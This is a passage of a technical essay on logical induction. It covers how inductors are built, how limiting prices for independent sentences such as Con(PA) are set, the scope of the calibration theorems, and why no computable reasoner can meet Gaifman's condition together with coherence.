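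In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues want non-dogmatism partly because it keeps the price of a possible new axiom from approaching 0, which would leave us dividing by smaller and smaller numbers. An inductor over PA can adopt Con(PA) as an axiom. It can also adopt the negation, because PA remains consistent when we add it. A limiting price of 1 for Con(PA) would suit adopting Con(PA) but interfere with adopting its negation.

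Some theories have infinitely many axioms, which raises another problem. An inductor over pure logic might give each axiom of ZFC a positive price but give probability 0 to all of them being true together, much as infinitely many fair coins have no chance of all landing heads. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen. If the axioms are consistent and a computer can list them, some positive number is less than or equal to the limiting price of every finite combination of them. (No computer can list all the truths of arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't apply to those.)

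### How to build an inductor

The results so far apply to every logical inductor, but they guarantee nothing about the price of a sentence on any particular day. If we take an inductor and set all its prices to 0 on day 23, it is still an inductor. The same is true if we change its prices on any finite number of days, because traders can only make a limited profit in that time.

Such changes don't affect the limiting prices. But two inductors over the same theory can have different limiting prices for an independent sentence, and Garrabrant and colleagues' construction of an inductor helps show how much those prices can differ.

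The simplest case is a single trader that deals in a single sentence. If it buys when the price is low and sells when the price is high, there is a price in between at which it does neither, because its orders change gradually with the price. If it buys at every price, we can set the price to $1, where it has nothing to gain. If it sells at every price, we can set the price to $0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist for many sentences at once. A computer can then search for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world, and so less than $1 over all the days.

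Garrabrant and colleagues then combine all the efficient traders into one large trader, which they call a trading firm. The firm contains many versions of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A version with a budget of b dollars trades less when it would otherwise risk losing more than that in some open world. The firm also multiplies the trades of the kth trader's version with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so that its total loss is at most $2.

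If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, one of its versions in the firm would too. That version's gains would be smaller but still unlimited, and the rest of the firm couldn't lose enough to cancel them, so the firm's total gains would also be unlimited. But we can set the prices so that the firm gains less than $1 in total, just as we did with a single trader. No efficient trader can exploit these prices, so they form a logical inductor.

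### Choosing the limiting price

We can choose the limiting price of any independent sentence S by adding one more trader to the firm. We pick a target price a, which can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. When the price of S is p, the trader buys a − p shares of S if p is below a, or sells p − a shares if p is above a.

Suppose the target is 0.9 and the price is 0.5. The trader buys 0.4 of a share for 20 cents. It gains 20 cents in worlds where S is true and loses 20 cents in worlds where S is false. Now take a weighted average of these results, with the target as the weight for "true". The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.16, which is the square of the distance between the price and the target. In general, the average result for one day is

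a(a − p)(1 − p) − (1 − a)(a − p)p = (a − p)².

We set the prices as before, so that the whole firm gains less than $1 in every world. The other traders together lose at most $2 in any open world, so the new trader gains less than $3. Because S is independent, there are always some open worlds where S is true and others where it is false. The trader gains less than $3 in both kinds, so the weighted average of its total gains is less than $3.

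But that average is the sum of (a − p)² over all the days so far. This sum stays below 3, so the price has to approach the target. If the target is 0.9, for example, the price is below 0.8 on fewer than 300 days, because each of those days adds more than 0.01 to the sum.

The new trader has no budget, so we need to check that other traders can't make unlimited gains at its expense. Its weighted average is never negative, and it gains less than $3 where S is true. With a target of 0.9, it therefore loses less than 3 × 0.9/0.1 = $27 where S is false, and even less where S is true. This limits what any other trader can gain, so the prices still form a logical inductor. The possible loss grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so the argument doesn't work for a target of 1. This is consistent with non-dogmatism, which forbids a limiting price of 1 for S.

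The argument also fails if S is a theorem, because S is eventually true in every open world. The limiting price of a theorem is 1 whatever anyone adds to the firm.

We can set the prices of several sentences at once in the same way. We list every combination of truth values for the sentences that is consistent with the theory, give each combination a positive weight, and add a trader that pushes the price of each combination towards its weight. If a person is coherent and certain of the theory's axioms, then for any finite list of sentences, some inductor has limiting prices as close as we like to that person's credences in those sentences.

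### Whether the price is a belief

Assuming that PA is 1-consistent, we can build one inductor over PA with a limiting price of 0.9 for Con(PA), and another with a limiting price of 0.01. Their limiting prices agree on every sentence that PA decides. The two inductors can use the same deductive process, and no sentence it produces will show that either price is wrong. The prices differ because we built the inductors with different targets, which we could have chosen at random. One could conclude that these prices aren't beliefs about anything, and only record how somebody chose to divide the weight among completions that the axioms leave open.

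A follower of de Finetti would be less troubled by this, because coherence constrains ordinary credences just as little. We usually expect evidence to bring people with different starting points closer together, and the deductive process provides none about Con(PA). But evidence can be missing in ordinary cases too. Two historians might still hold different beliefs about what Julius Caesar ate on the morning he died, even though probably nothing will ever settle the question.

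The price of Con(PA) is also related to other prices as a belief about consistency should be related to other beliefs. PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to Gödel's sentence G, so the two have the same limiting price. Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA), so the limiting price of Con(ZFC) can't be higher than that of Con(PA). If a credence is a readiness to act, as Ramsey thought, a price at which the inductor will buy or sell any number of shares looks like a credence.

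This seems enough to call the price a credence, but it doesn't show what the credence is about. Hamkins and a realist about sets could both accept a limiting price of 0.5 for CH and the mathematics behind it, yet disagree about whether any one completion is correct.

A realist can object to how the inductor treats Con(PA). Someone who believes that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers should also believe that PA is consistent, since true sentences can't lead to a contradiction. An inductor over PA becomes certain of each axiom, but nothing in its construction corresponds to the further belief that the axioms are true of the natural numbers.

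A mathematician whose credence in Con(ZFC) is 0.9 can also give reasons for it, such as that people have long used ZFC without finding a contradiction. Someone who picks 0.9 at random and adds the trader described above has no such reasons, but the resulting prices satisfy the logical induction criterion equally well.

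## What the calibration theorems promise, and about which sentences

If the limiting price of Con(PA) is a belief, we want a way to tell whether it is a good one, and calibration is the obvious test. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that good mathematical reasoning should have. They design logical inductors to have only two of them: a computer can calculate the prices, and no efficient trader can exploit them. They derive calibration, one of the other ten, from these two. But the derivation works only for sentences that the theory decides, and Con(PA) isn't one of them.

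### Checking prices against proofs

To test calibration, we need a long list of sentences, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A program must be able to write out the list quickly, but the sentences can be as hard to decide as we like. On day n, we take the probability assigned to φₙ, written Pₙ(φₙ), and compare it with Thm(φₙ), which is 1 if the theory proves φₙ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the theory decides every sentence on the list, and infinitely many of these sentences have prices between 75 and 85 cents. By a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call Recurring Calibration, if the proportion of theorems among the sentences in that price range converges as the list gets longer, it converges to a number between 0.75 and 0.85. If it doesn't converge, it still repeatedly comes as close as we like to some number in that range. The same is true for any other range of prices.

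The range needs soft edges, so that a price near either end counts for less than one in the middle. Suppose the nth sentence in a list is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices approach 80 cents. If we looked at all the prices from 70 cents up to but not including 80, every sentence we found would be true, and the market would seem badly calibrated. With soft edges, prices just below 80 cents count for almost nothing. The calibration theorem requires the weights of the prices in the range to add up to infinity, and here they don't. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) points out that earlier work on forecasting, including a method by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, also relies on tests that change continuously with the forecast.

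The proportion of theorems may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a group is equivalent to the claim that a particular far-off digit of pi is even, and each group uses a new digit. Someone who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But each group, once complete, makes up more than 90% of the list so far, so the proportion of theorems is above 90% after a group with an even digit and below 10% after one with an odd digit. It passes through 50% whenever it moves between the two, which is all that Recurring Calibration requires.

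Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose that all the odd-numbered sentences on a list are theorems, along with 60% of the even-numbered ones. Someone who prices every sentence at 80 cents is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who notices the pattern can do much better. Recurring Unbiasedness rules this out. Choose a weight wₙ from 0 to 1 for each sentence, using any efficient rule. The rule can take past and present prices into account, as long as the weights change continuously with the prices and add up to infinity. The weighted average error after n sentences is

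[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − Thm(φ₁)) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − Thm(φₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the theory decides every sentence, this average keeps returning as close as we like to 0, and if it converges, its limit is 0. In the example, we can give the even-numbered sentences a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The average error is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so no logical inductor can keep setting these prices. Recurring Calibration is the special case in which the weights pick out a range of prices.

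Suppose the average error did not keep returning to 0. Each new sentence changes the average less than the one before, so the average must eventually stay on one side of 0. If it stays below 0 by some margin, the sentences are underpriced on average. A trader can buy a small amount of each until it has used up a fixed budget, wait until the theory has decided all of them, and collect a profit. Other traders can do the same with later stretches of the list, and a single trader that copies them all in turn exploits the prices. The argument requires the theory to decide the sentences, because only then are the shares worth the same in every open world.

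### When the results arrive in time

The average error converges to 0 if results arrive quickly enough. In Unbiasedness from Feedback, the weights select sentences spaced so far apart that a reasonably fast program can determine whether one is a theorem before the market has to price the next. If we space the sentences we take from the groups about digits of pi this way, the swings disappear.

The proof uses a trader that reinvests its winnings. Suppose the prices are always 50 cents but 60% of the sentences are theorems. A trader with $100 buys ten shares for $5. By the time the next sentence comes up, the result is available, and the trader can sell its shares for about $10 if the sentence is a theorem or almost nothing if it isn't, so its wealth rises or falls by 5%. If it always bets the same fraction, then after ten sentences, six of them theorems, its wealth has been multiplied by about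 1.05⁶ × 0.95⁴, or roughly 1.09. Its wealth can keep growing at this rate without the trader ever risking more than it started with. In the original list of groups, a trader would have to buy thousands of shares before learning anything about the digit they all depend on.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves a calibration theorem for an idealised sequence predictor, and the theorem holds for every sequence. This predictor sees each outcome before making the next prediction. A logical inductor often has to wait much longer for an outcome, so some of the results about it guarantee only that the error will keep returning to 0.

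Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies is about individual prices rather than averages. Suppose that the theory decides every sentence on a list, and that the proportion of theorems is p in any selection made using the kind of weights described above. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. For example, let the nth sentence be "The digit of pi at position A(n) is a 7", where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4) has more digits than anyone could write down. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where a 7 is more or less likely than usual, the prices approach 10 cents. Nobody has proved that the digits are this unpredictable.

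### What counts as being right

All four theorems require the theory to decide every sentence on the list, and they compare prices with what the theory proves, not with what is true. If the theory proves only truths, the two comparisons give the same result for decidable sentences, but the theorems assume only that the theory is consistent.

If PA is consistent, so is the theory we get by adding the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom. This second theory proves every sentence on a list of sentences that express the inconsistency of PA in different ways. A logical inductor over the theory therefore gives them prices that approach $1, and its average error approaches 0. By the standard of the theorems, these prices are perfectly calibrated. Yet if PA is consistent, every sentence on the list is false in the standard model.

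This can't happen with the digits of pi, because a consistent theory that can calculate a digit proves its correct value and so can't also prove something false about it. For lists like this one, calibration needs no more realism than the belief that calculations have definite results, which only ultrafinitists reject.

### Portfolios of independent sentences

One of the theorems, Recurring Unbiasedness, does extend to some bets on independent sentences. A portfolio consists of cash and shares in sentences, and its value in a completion depends on which of those sentences are true there. Some portfolios have the same value in every completion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for lists of these portfolios, provided their size is bounded. The average difference between a portfolio's price and its fixed value keeps returning to 0, and if it converges, it converges to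 0.

The simplest example is one share of CH and one of its negation, which are together worth $1 in every completion of ZFC. A less trivial example is one share of "CH is true and the nth digit of pi is a 7" and one of "CH is false and the nth digit of pi is a 7", where the nth digit is the one in the Ackermann example. If the digit is a 7, ZFC decides neither sentence, but exactly one of them is true in each completion, so the two shares are together worth $1. If the digit isn't a 7, ZFC refutes both sentences and the shares are worthless. The portfolio therefore has a definite value whether or not CH has a truth value.

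If the digits are unpredictable, the total price of the two shares approaches 10 cents. The split depends on the price of CH. Conditional prices also form a logical inductor, so the price of "the nth digit is a 7" given CH approaches 10 cents too. If the price of CH settles at 90 cents, the two shares will cost about 9 cents and 1 cent, and if it settles at 20 cents, about 2 cents and 8 cents. We can check the total against the digits of pi, but no proof in ZFC will show whether the split is right.

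### Why the theorems can't cover every sentence

The theorem would be false without the requirement that the theory decides every sentence, if a sentence still scored 1 when it is a theorem and 0 otherwise. Let S be any independent sentence, and consider the list S, not-S, S, not-S and so on. The prices of S and not-S approach a total of $1, so the average price on this list approaches 50 cents. The theory proves neither sentence, so the average score is 0. The average error therefore approaches 0.5 for every logical inductor, whatever its limiting price for S.

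No fixed score between 0 and 1 for independent sentences would match the prices on every list. To match the prices on this list, the score would have to be 0.5. Another list could repeat three sentences in turn: there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers, there are exactly ℵ₂, and there are more than ℵ₂. Each is independent of ZFC, and each completion of ZFC makes exactly one of them true. Their prices approach a total of $1, so the average price on that list is about 33 cents, and the score would have to be 1/3.

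If PA is consistent, no computer program can remove the independent sentences from every list. With such a program, we could determine whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA by searching for a proof or a refutation while checking whether the program removes the sentence as independent. No program can determine this for every sentence if PA is consistent. Anyone applying the calibration theorems therefore needs to know in advance that the theory decides the sentences, as we do for sentences about the digits of pi.

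### What happens if we use truth instead

The calibration theorems don't hold for independent sentences even if we score them as a realist naturally would, giving 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. For arithmetic, "true" here means true in the standard model.

Let the nth sentence on a list be "PA is consistent and n = n". PA proves that each of these is equivalent to Con(PA), so if the limiting price of Con(PA) is 0.7, the price of the nth sentence on day n also approaches 0.7. If PA is consistent, every sentence on the list is true and scores 1, so the average price stays about 0.3 too low forever. As with Con(PA) itself, a trader who keeps buying these shares doesn't exploit the prices.

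We can make the same point with sentences that aren't equivalent, which answers the objection that the list repeats one sentence in different forms and so counts a single mistake infinitely often. We start with PA, add the axiom that PA is consistent, then add the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. The nth sentence is that the nth of these theories is consistent. If PA is 1-consistent, all these sentences are true and PA decides none of them. Each implies Con(PA), so their prices can't stay above 0.7 by any fixed margin, and the average price is still at least 0.3 too low in the long run.

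A realist can prefer an inductor with a limiting price of 0.99 for Con(PA), whose average error on the first list is only 0.01. But the limiting price is below 1 for every inductor over PA, so some error always remains. Realism justifies saying that one inductor is closer to the truth than another, but it doesn't make any inductor's prices more accurate.

We don't need realism to see that the prices for the list of disguises are wrong. In every completion, the sentences are either all true or all false. An average price of 0.7 is therefore either 0.3 too low or 0.7 too high, so it is wrong by at least 0.3 whichever completion we choose. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops bounds of this kind, which use logical relations between questions to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated without using the correct answers. In one of its examples,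 the forecaster's average answers are coherent, but if we group the answers by value, they are off by at least 1/16 whatever the truth is. The paper also notes that a bound of 0 does not establish good calibration, because a forecaster can be badly calibrated without breaking any rule of logic.

When independent sentences have little to do with each other, whether there is a single answer about calibration can depend on realism. CH says that ℵ₁ is the number of sets of natural numbers. We can ask the same question about larger sizes: is ℵ₂ the number of subsets of a set of size ℵ₁, is ℵ₃ the number of subsets of a set of size ℵ₂, and so on? William Easton's work on forcing showed that if ZFC is consistent, it is consistent with any combination of answers. Some inductor over ZFC has limiting prices close to 0.7 for a yes to each of the first thousand questions. In some completions of ZFC 700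 of the answers are yes, in others all of them are, and in others none are. A realist about sets thinks that there is one correct count, and that the prices are well or badly calibrated depending on what it is. A pluralist like Hamkins would say that the prices are well calibrated for some universes and badly calibrated for others. The theorems don't favour any particular count.

The inductor gets no report of the results. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* cites a theorem of Philip Dawid's, by which a Bayesian forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Dawid's forecaster learns how each forecast turned out before making the next. If she were working through the disguised versions of Con(PA), she would learn after the first whether PA is consistent, and would give all the others a credence of 1 or 0. Without such reports, she would go on giving each a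 credence of 0.7. She would then believe there was a 70% chance that her average credence was 0.3 too low and a 30% chance that it was 0.7 too high. Her expected error would be zero, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7, but she would be certain that she was miscalibrated. A fact about Con(PA) affects her forecasts only if someone tells her what it is.

### How much truth the theorems themselves need

The theorems themselves could still require some realism. They are about infinite sequences of prices, and they assume that a market is a logical inductor. How much of mathematics must be determinate for there to be a fact about whether a market is one?

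The answer that follows is not from Garrabrant and colleagues, but it uses only their definitions. Take a particular program for setting prices and a particular deductive process. No efficient trader exploits the prices if and only if:

For every trader and every sum b, if the trader's holdings are worth at least −b dollars in every open world on every day, then there is a sum c such that they are worth at most c dollars in every open world on every day.

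If the trader's losses are unbounded, there is a suitable day n for every b. If they are bounded, there is no such day once b is large enough, so the sentence requires some c that the trader's gains never exceed. In both cases, the trader doesn't exploit the prices.

A computer can carry out the test inside this sentence. All prices are fractions, and a trader has dealt in only finitely many sentences by any given day, so the computer has finitely many combinations of truth values to check. A computer can also list all the efficient traders by listing every program with every possible limit on its running time. The sentence therefore has three quantifiers, "for every", "there are" and "for every", in front of a computable test, a form logicians call Pi-3. The further requirements, such as that the program always produces a price, are no more complex. So "this market is a logical inductor"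 is an arithmetical claim of at most Pi-3 form.

Whether a given market is a logical inductor is a question about numbers, so forcing can't change the answer. Someone who thinks, as Feferman did, that arithmetic is definite but CH is not can therefore accept that there is a fact about which markets are logical inductors, including markets that set a price for CH. Someone who accepts truth values only for Pi-1 and Sigma-1 sentences can't assume this.

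This matters for some markets, such as one that copies a logical inductor's prices until the 215-state machine halts and prices everything at 0 from then on. This market is a logical inductor if the machine runs forever, but not if it halts, because a trader could then buy theorems for nothing every day. ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that the market is a logical inductor. A formalist who denies that there is a fact about whether the machine runs forever must also deny that there is a fact about whether the market is a logical inductor. In practice, nobody will ever notice a difference between this market and the one it copies unless ZFC turns out to be inconsistent.

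Garrabrant and colleagues prove a calibration theorem for the market they construct. A formalist can do the mathematics perfectly well by accepting that the theorem follows from the usual axioms and taking no position on whether it is true.

Someone who wants to use the prices has to believe more than that ZFC proves the theorems. Suppose an engineer has relied on the prices for the results of long calculations and finds that they have been 5% too high on average. Recurring Unbiasedness implies that for every day there is a later day on which the average error is below 1%. This is a Pi-2 claim, and if ZFC were consistent but not 1-consistent, it could prove the claim even though the error never fell that low. The 1-consistency of ZFC would be enough to rule this out, but that is itself a Pi-2 claim. Unbiasedness from Feedback requires still more trust in ZFC, because it implies that after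 some day the error stays below 1% forever, and even a 1-consistent theory can prove false claims of that form.

The formalist might instead predict, as Kanovei did with Con(ZFC), that nobody will ever observe these theorems to fail. In Kanovei's case, a failure would be a contradiction that people could write down and check. But the calibration theorems allow prices to be wrong for any finite number of days, so no record of prices could ever conflict with them, and the prediction gives the engineer nothing to rely on.

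The construction does support the prediction that the kth trader's version with a budget of b dollars can never gain as much as 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars on its own. This follows, after scaling, because the trading firm gains less than $1 and its members lose at most $2. The prediction is a Pi-1 claim, and anyone who found a day on which it failed could show others the calculation. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If that trader made 10 cents a day from a bias in the prices, it would take almost 63 million days to reach the limit. The engineer can rely on this limit without taking a view on Pi-2 or Pi-3 sentences, but she can infer very little from it about the prices she will see.

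## Whether a computable reasoner can converge on arithmetical truth

If PA is consistent, a realist would say that every logical inductor over PA assigns Con(PA) too low a probability, because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability below 1. Suppose that every sentence of arithmetic is true or false in the standard model, and that some other program can compute forever and revise its credences every day. How many arithmetical truths could it eventually get right?

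### Believing a sentence until a counterexample appears

A very simple rule converges to the truth on every Pi-1 sentence, including Con(PA), Con(ZFC) and Goldbach's conjecture. On day n, the program looks for a counterexample among the numbers up to n, and gives the sentence credence 0 if it finds one and credence 1 if it doesn't. If the sentence is true, the credence is 1 from the start. If the sentence is false and the smallest counterexample is k, the credence is 0 from day k onwards. The rule would also be right from the start about the disguised versions of Con(PA) to which every logical inductor gives too little credence.

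However, the rule gives no sign of when it has reached its final answer, and some of its mistakes last a long time. For example, "No number is equal to 10^100" is a false Pi-1 sentence that PA refutes in a few lines, but the rule assigns it credence 1 for 10^100 days.

Savelyev (2020) studies machines that can assert a sentence and later withdraw it. A machine stably asserts a sentence if it asserts it at some point and never withdraws it afterwards. A machine that asserts each Pi-1 sentence, and withdraws it if it finds a counterexample, stably asserts exactly the true Pi-1 sentences. No ordinary computable list of theorems contains exactly those sentences. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) gives the polynomial equations with no whole-number solutions as a typical example of what these machines can list. The paper also proves analogues of both Gödel incompleteness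 theorems for systems of this kind, so allowing retraction does not remove incompleteness.

### Why no such rule works for Pi-2 sentences

The twin prime conjecture illustrates how convergence can fail one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. A program could search for larger and larger pairs of twin primes, answering "true" on days when it finds a new pair and "false" on other days. If the conjecture is false, the program eventually answers "false" every day. If the conjecture is true, the program answers "true" infinitely often, but it may also answer "false" infinitely often and so never settle.

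For any single sentence, some program gives the right answer, because either "always answer true" or "always answer false" is correct. The problem is to find one program that works for all Pi-2 sentences. Call a set of sentences limit-computable if some program, asked every day whether a given sentence is in the set, changes its answer only finitely often and ends up with the right one. By Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma, from 1959, a set is limit-computable if and only if we can define both the set and its complement by Pi-2 formulas.

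We only need the easier half of the lemma. If a program settles on the right answer for every sentence, then a sentence is outside the set exactly when, for every day, there is a later day on which the program answers "no". This is a Pi-2 definition.

Now suppose that a program settles on the right answer for every Pi-2 sentence. Gödel's method lets us write a sentence L equivalent to the following:

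"For every day, there is a later day on which the program answers 'false' to L."

L is a Pi-2 sentence, and the program doesn't settle on its correct truth value. If L is true, the program answers "false" infinitely often, so it doesn't settle on "true". If L is false, the program answers "false" only finitely often, so it doesn't settle on "false".

The same problem arises for credences. If a program's credences approached 1 for true Pi-2 sentences and 0 for false ones, we could turn it into a program of the kind we have just ruled out by reading any credence above 0.5 as "true" and any other as "false". So no program can converge to the truth about all of arithmetic.

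### Gaifman's condition

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 a condition that connects credences in general claims with credences in their instances. For every formula F,

P(every n has F) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)),

where the limit is taken as n increases. If P is coherent, the left side can't be larger than the right, since the general claim implies all its instances. But it can be smaller. The difference is the probability of the models in which 0, 1, 2 and so on all have F but some other element doesn't. That element has to be nonstandard, and Gaifman's condition gives these models a total probability of 0.

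There are only countably many formulas, so we can exclude the unwanted models for all of them at once and still have a probability of 1 left over. The models that remain agree with the standard model about every sentence. They agree about individual calculations, as all models of PA do. If they also agree about F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, they must agree about "every n has F", because this sentence can no longer fail at a nonstandard element alone. We can work up to longer sentences in this way. (Some of the remaining models still have nonstandard elements, but they make the same sentences true as the standard model, so they don't affect anyone's credences.)

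Anyone who satisfies the full condition and is certain of PA's axioms therefore has a credence of 1 in every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 in every false one. Such a reasoner cannot be uncertain about the twin prime conjecture, and no program can approach these credences.

### Ravens and universal claims

The condition leaves more room for doubt if the language also describes things that the axioms don't settle. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, require it for a language that can talk about functions and properties as well as individual objects. They want a reasoner who keeps seeing black ravens to become more and more confident that all ravens are black. By the definition of conditional probability,

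P(all are black, given that the first n are) = P(all are black) / P(the first n are black).

Suppose the reasoner starts with a credence of 0.2 that all ravens are black. After it observes that the first n ravens are black, its credence in the general claim becomes 0.2 / P(the first n are black). If P(the first n are black) falls towards 0.2 as n increases, this credence approaches 1. If it falls only to 0.5, the credence never exceeds 0.4, however many black ravens the reasoner observes. Gaifman's condition rules out this second case.

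Learning also requires a positive credence in the generalisation at the start. Hutter and colleagues consider a reasoner who treats each raven's colour as an independent toss of a fair coin. After seeing a million black ravens, this reasoner still assigns probability 1/2 to the next one being black and remains certain that some raven is not black.

Hutter and colleagues prove that a reasoner can learn every general claim that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives a positive probability to every sentence with a separating model. A model is separating if, whenever two functions that the language can name differ, they differ for some input that the language can also name. For the natural numbers, this excludes a model in which a general claim fails only at an element without a numeral.

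To show that such probabilities exist, Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have separating models, choose one such model for each sentence, and give the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, and every sentence on the list has a probability of at least the weight of its own model. But no program can carry this out in general, because it would have to determine which sentences have separating models.

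A reasoner that is certain of PA's axioms and satisfies Gaifman's condition can't give a positive probability to every sentence consistent with those axioms. If PA is consistent, the denial of Con(PA) is consistent with its axioms, but Gaifman's condition gives that denial a probability of 0 because no natural number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

Gaifman's condition applies to the limit, when no instances remain unchecked. It therefore avoids the objection that checking instances should never bring anyone close to certainty because infinitely many are always left. The condition doesn't determine how many checks would justify a credence of 0.9, which depends on the reasoner's starting credences. In the limit, a realist who means the ordinary numbers by "every number" has nothing left to doubt. If an inductor still gives Con(PA) only 0.7, the other 0.3 is for nonstandard elements,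 which the realist wasn't talking about. Realism therefore makes the condition attractive as an ideal, but it doesn't help a program satisfy it.

### The cost of certainty about Pi-1 sentences

We might require only the part of Gaifman's condition that concerns Pi-1 sentences, namely that the price of each true one approach $1. The simple rule meets this requirement, but it assigns no credences to more complicated sentences. The difficulty arises when a program must also price those sentences in a way that respects their logical relations.

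The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) announces a theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up after a July 2013 workshop. They proved that if a computable probability distribution converges to 1 on true Pi-1 sentences and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Pi-2 sentences.

A short argument shows how this happens. We assume that the price of every true Pi-1 sentence approaches $1, and that the program follows two rules of coherence:

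- If the price of A approaches $1 and PA proves that A implies B, the price of B approaches $1.
- If the price of not-A approaches $1, the price of A approaches 0.

Let D be the Pi-2 sentence "For every day, there is a later day on which the price of D is below one cent". Suppose D is false. Then after some day N, the price of D is always at least one cent. This fact about N is a true Pi-1 sentence, so its price approaches $1. It implies not-D, so the price of not-D also approaches $1, and the price of D approaches $0. But then the price of D falls below one cent after day N, which is a contradiction.

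So D is true, and its price is below one cent on infinitely many days. If the price converges, its limit is at most one cent. We can replace one cent with any positive amount, and the sentence stays short if the amount is easy to write down, as 10^(−1,000,000) is. A program that gets every Pi-1 sentence right therefore has to treat some true Pi-2 sentences as almost certainly false, at least from time to time.

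If we also require every price to converge, no program can satisfy the conditions at all. We can show this with a device like Rosser's, which compares two things to see which comes first. Let E be the sentence:

"There is a day after which the price of E stays below 60 cents, and no earlier day after which it stays above 40 cents."

If the price of E converges, it must eventually stay below 60 cents, above 40 cents, or both. In each case that occurs, there is a first day after which the price stays in that range.

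Suppose the price starts to stay below 60 cents first, or starts to stay below 60 cents and above 40 cents on the same day. The statement that it stays below 60 cents from then on is a true Pi-1 sentence. Together with finitely many calculations, it implies E, so the price of E approaches $1 and can't stay below 60 cents. Now suppose the price starts to stay above 40 cents first. The statement that it stays above 40 cents from then on is also a true Pi-1 sentence. Together with finitely many calculations, it implies not-E, so the price of E approaches 0 and can't stay above 40 cents. Both cases are impossible, so the price of E never converges.

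Garrabrant and colleagues list Gaifman's condition for Pi-1 sentences among the properties one might want from good reasoning, but note that no computable method can satisfy both this condition and coherence in the limit. They take Sawin and Demski's theorem to show that a computable reasoner that satisfies the condition and is non-dogmatic cannot have even a weak form of coherence. It follows that the probabilities constructed by Hutter and colleagues have no computable approximation.

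### Trusting every finite check

Logical inductors are computable, coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic, so they must violate Gaifman's condition. They violate it for Con(PA), for example. Let F(n) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in PA has n or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, it proves F(n) for each n, so the limiting price of "F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)" is 1 for every n. Gaifman's condition then requires the limiting price of "F(n) holds for every n" to be 1 too. But that sentence is Con(PA), whose limiting price is below 1. If that price is 0.7, it is 0.3 lower than the condition requires.

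The probability that the inductor assigns to F(f(n)) on day n approaches 1 for any computable function f, however fast it grows, so the inductor isn't simply waiting for PA to prove each F(n). The sentences are easy to write down because they can contain a short description of f instead of the huge number f(n).

If infinitely many of these sentences were priced below 90 cents, a trader could profit from them as from any other underpriced theorems. The same argument works for the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, even for an inductor over PA, because PA can check any finite number of ZFC's proofs. If ZFC is consistent, none of these checks will find a contradiction.

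Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim much for these two theorems alone, because a rule that counts every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction would satisfy them too. The inductor does better than this rule on inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists such theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to find by day n.

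A similar contrast holds for the 215-state machine that halts only if ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose it runs forever. For every computable f, the probability that an inductor over PA assigns on day n to "this machine halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0, but its probability for "this machine halts" converges to a value above 0. The first probability is the useful one for anybody deciding how long to wait, and a realist can find error only in the second.

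### Adding Gaifman's condition to logical induction

We could try to remove this error by changing the deductive process. Suppose it lists every Pi-1 sentence it hasn't yet refuted and withdraws a sentence when a counterexample appears, like one of Savelyev's machines. The true Pi-1 sentences would then stay on the list forever. But the definition of exploitation assumes that a world, once ruled out, stays ruled out. With withdrawals, a trader could have a guaranteed profit in all the open worlds one day and face a large loss the next, when some worlds reopen. Even with a suitable new definition, the argument about E would still show that prices couldn't all converge if they followed the two rules and gave every true Pi-1 sentence a limit of $1.

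A more cautious approach is to add selected Pi-1 sentences as permanent axioms. An inductor can adopt Con(PA), then the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on. Each addition raises the prices of some true sentences to $1. But if a program can list all the additions and the theory containing them all is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem that theory doesn't prove its own consistency statement, which is a true Pi-1 sentence whose limiting price is still below $1.

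Other designs start from a prior over sentences and update it by Bayes's rule. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes one by Sam Eisenstat, which draws sentences at random, one after another, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere in the sequence. Eisenstat designed the method to stop an adversary from driving a reasoner's credences up and down forever by choosing which theorems to reveal. It does so, and the credences converge to a coherent distribution. This improves on earlier priors, but it also means that if a program can compute the credences, they can't converge to 1 on every true Pi-1 sentence.

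### The probability of all the truths together

In the limit, a logical inductor assigns probability zero to the completion that contains exactly the truths of arithmetic. This is because any single completion with positive probability must be limit-computable, and the set of arithmetical truths is not.

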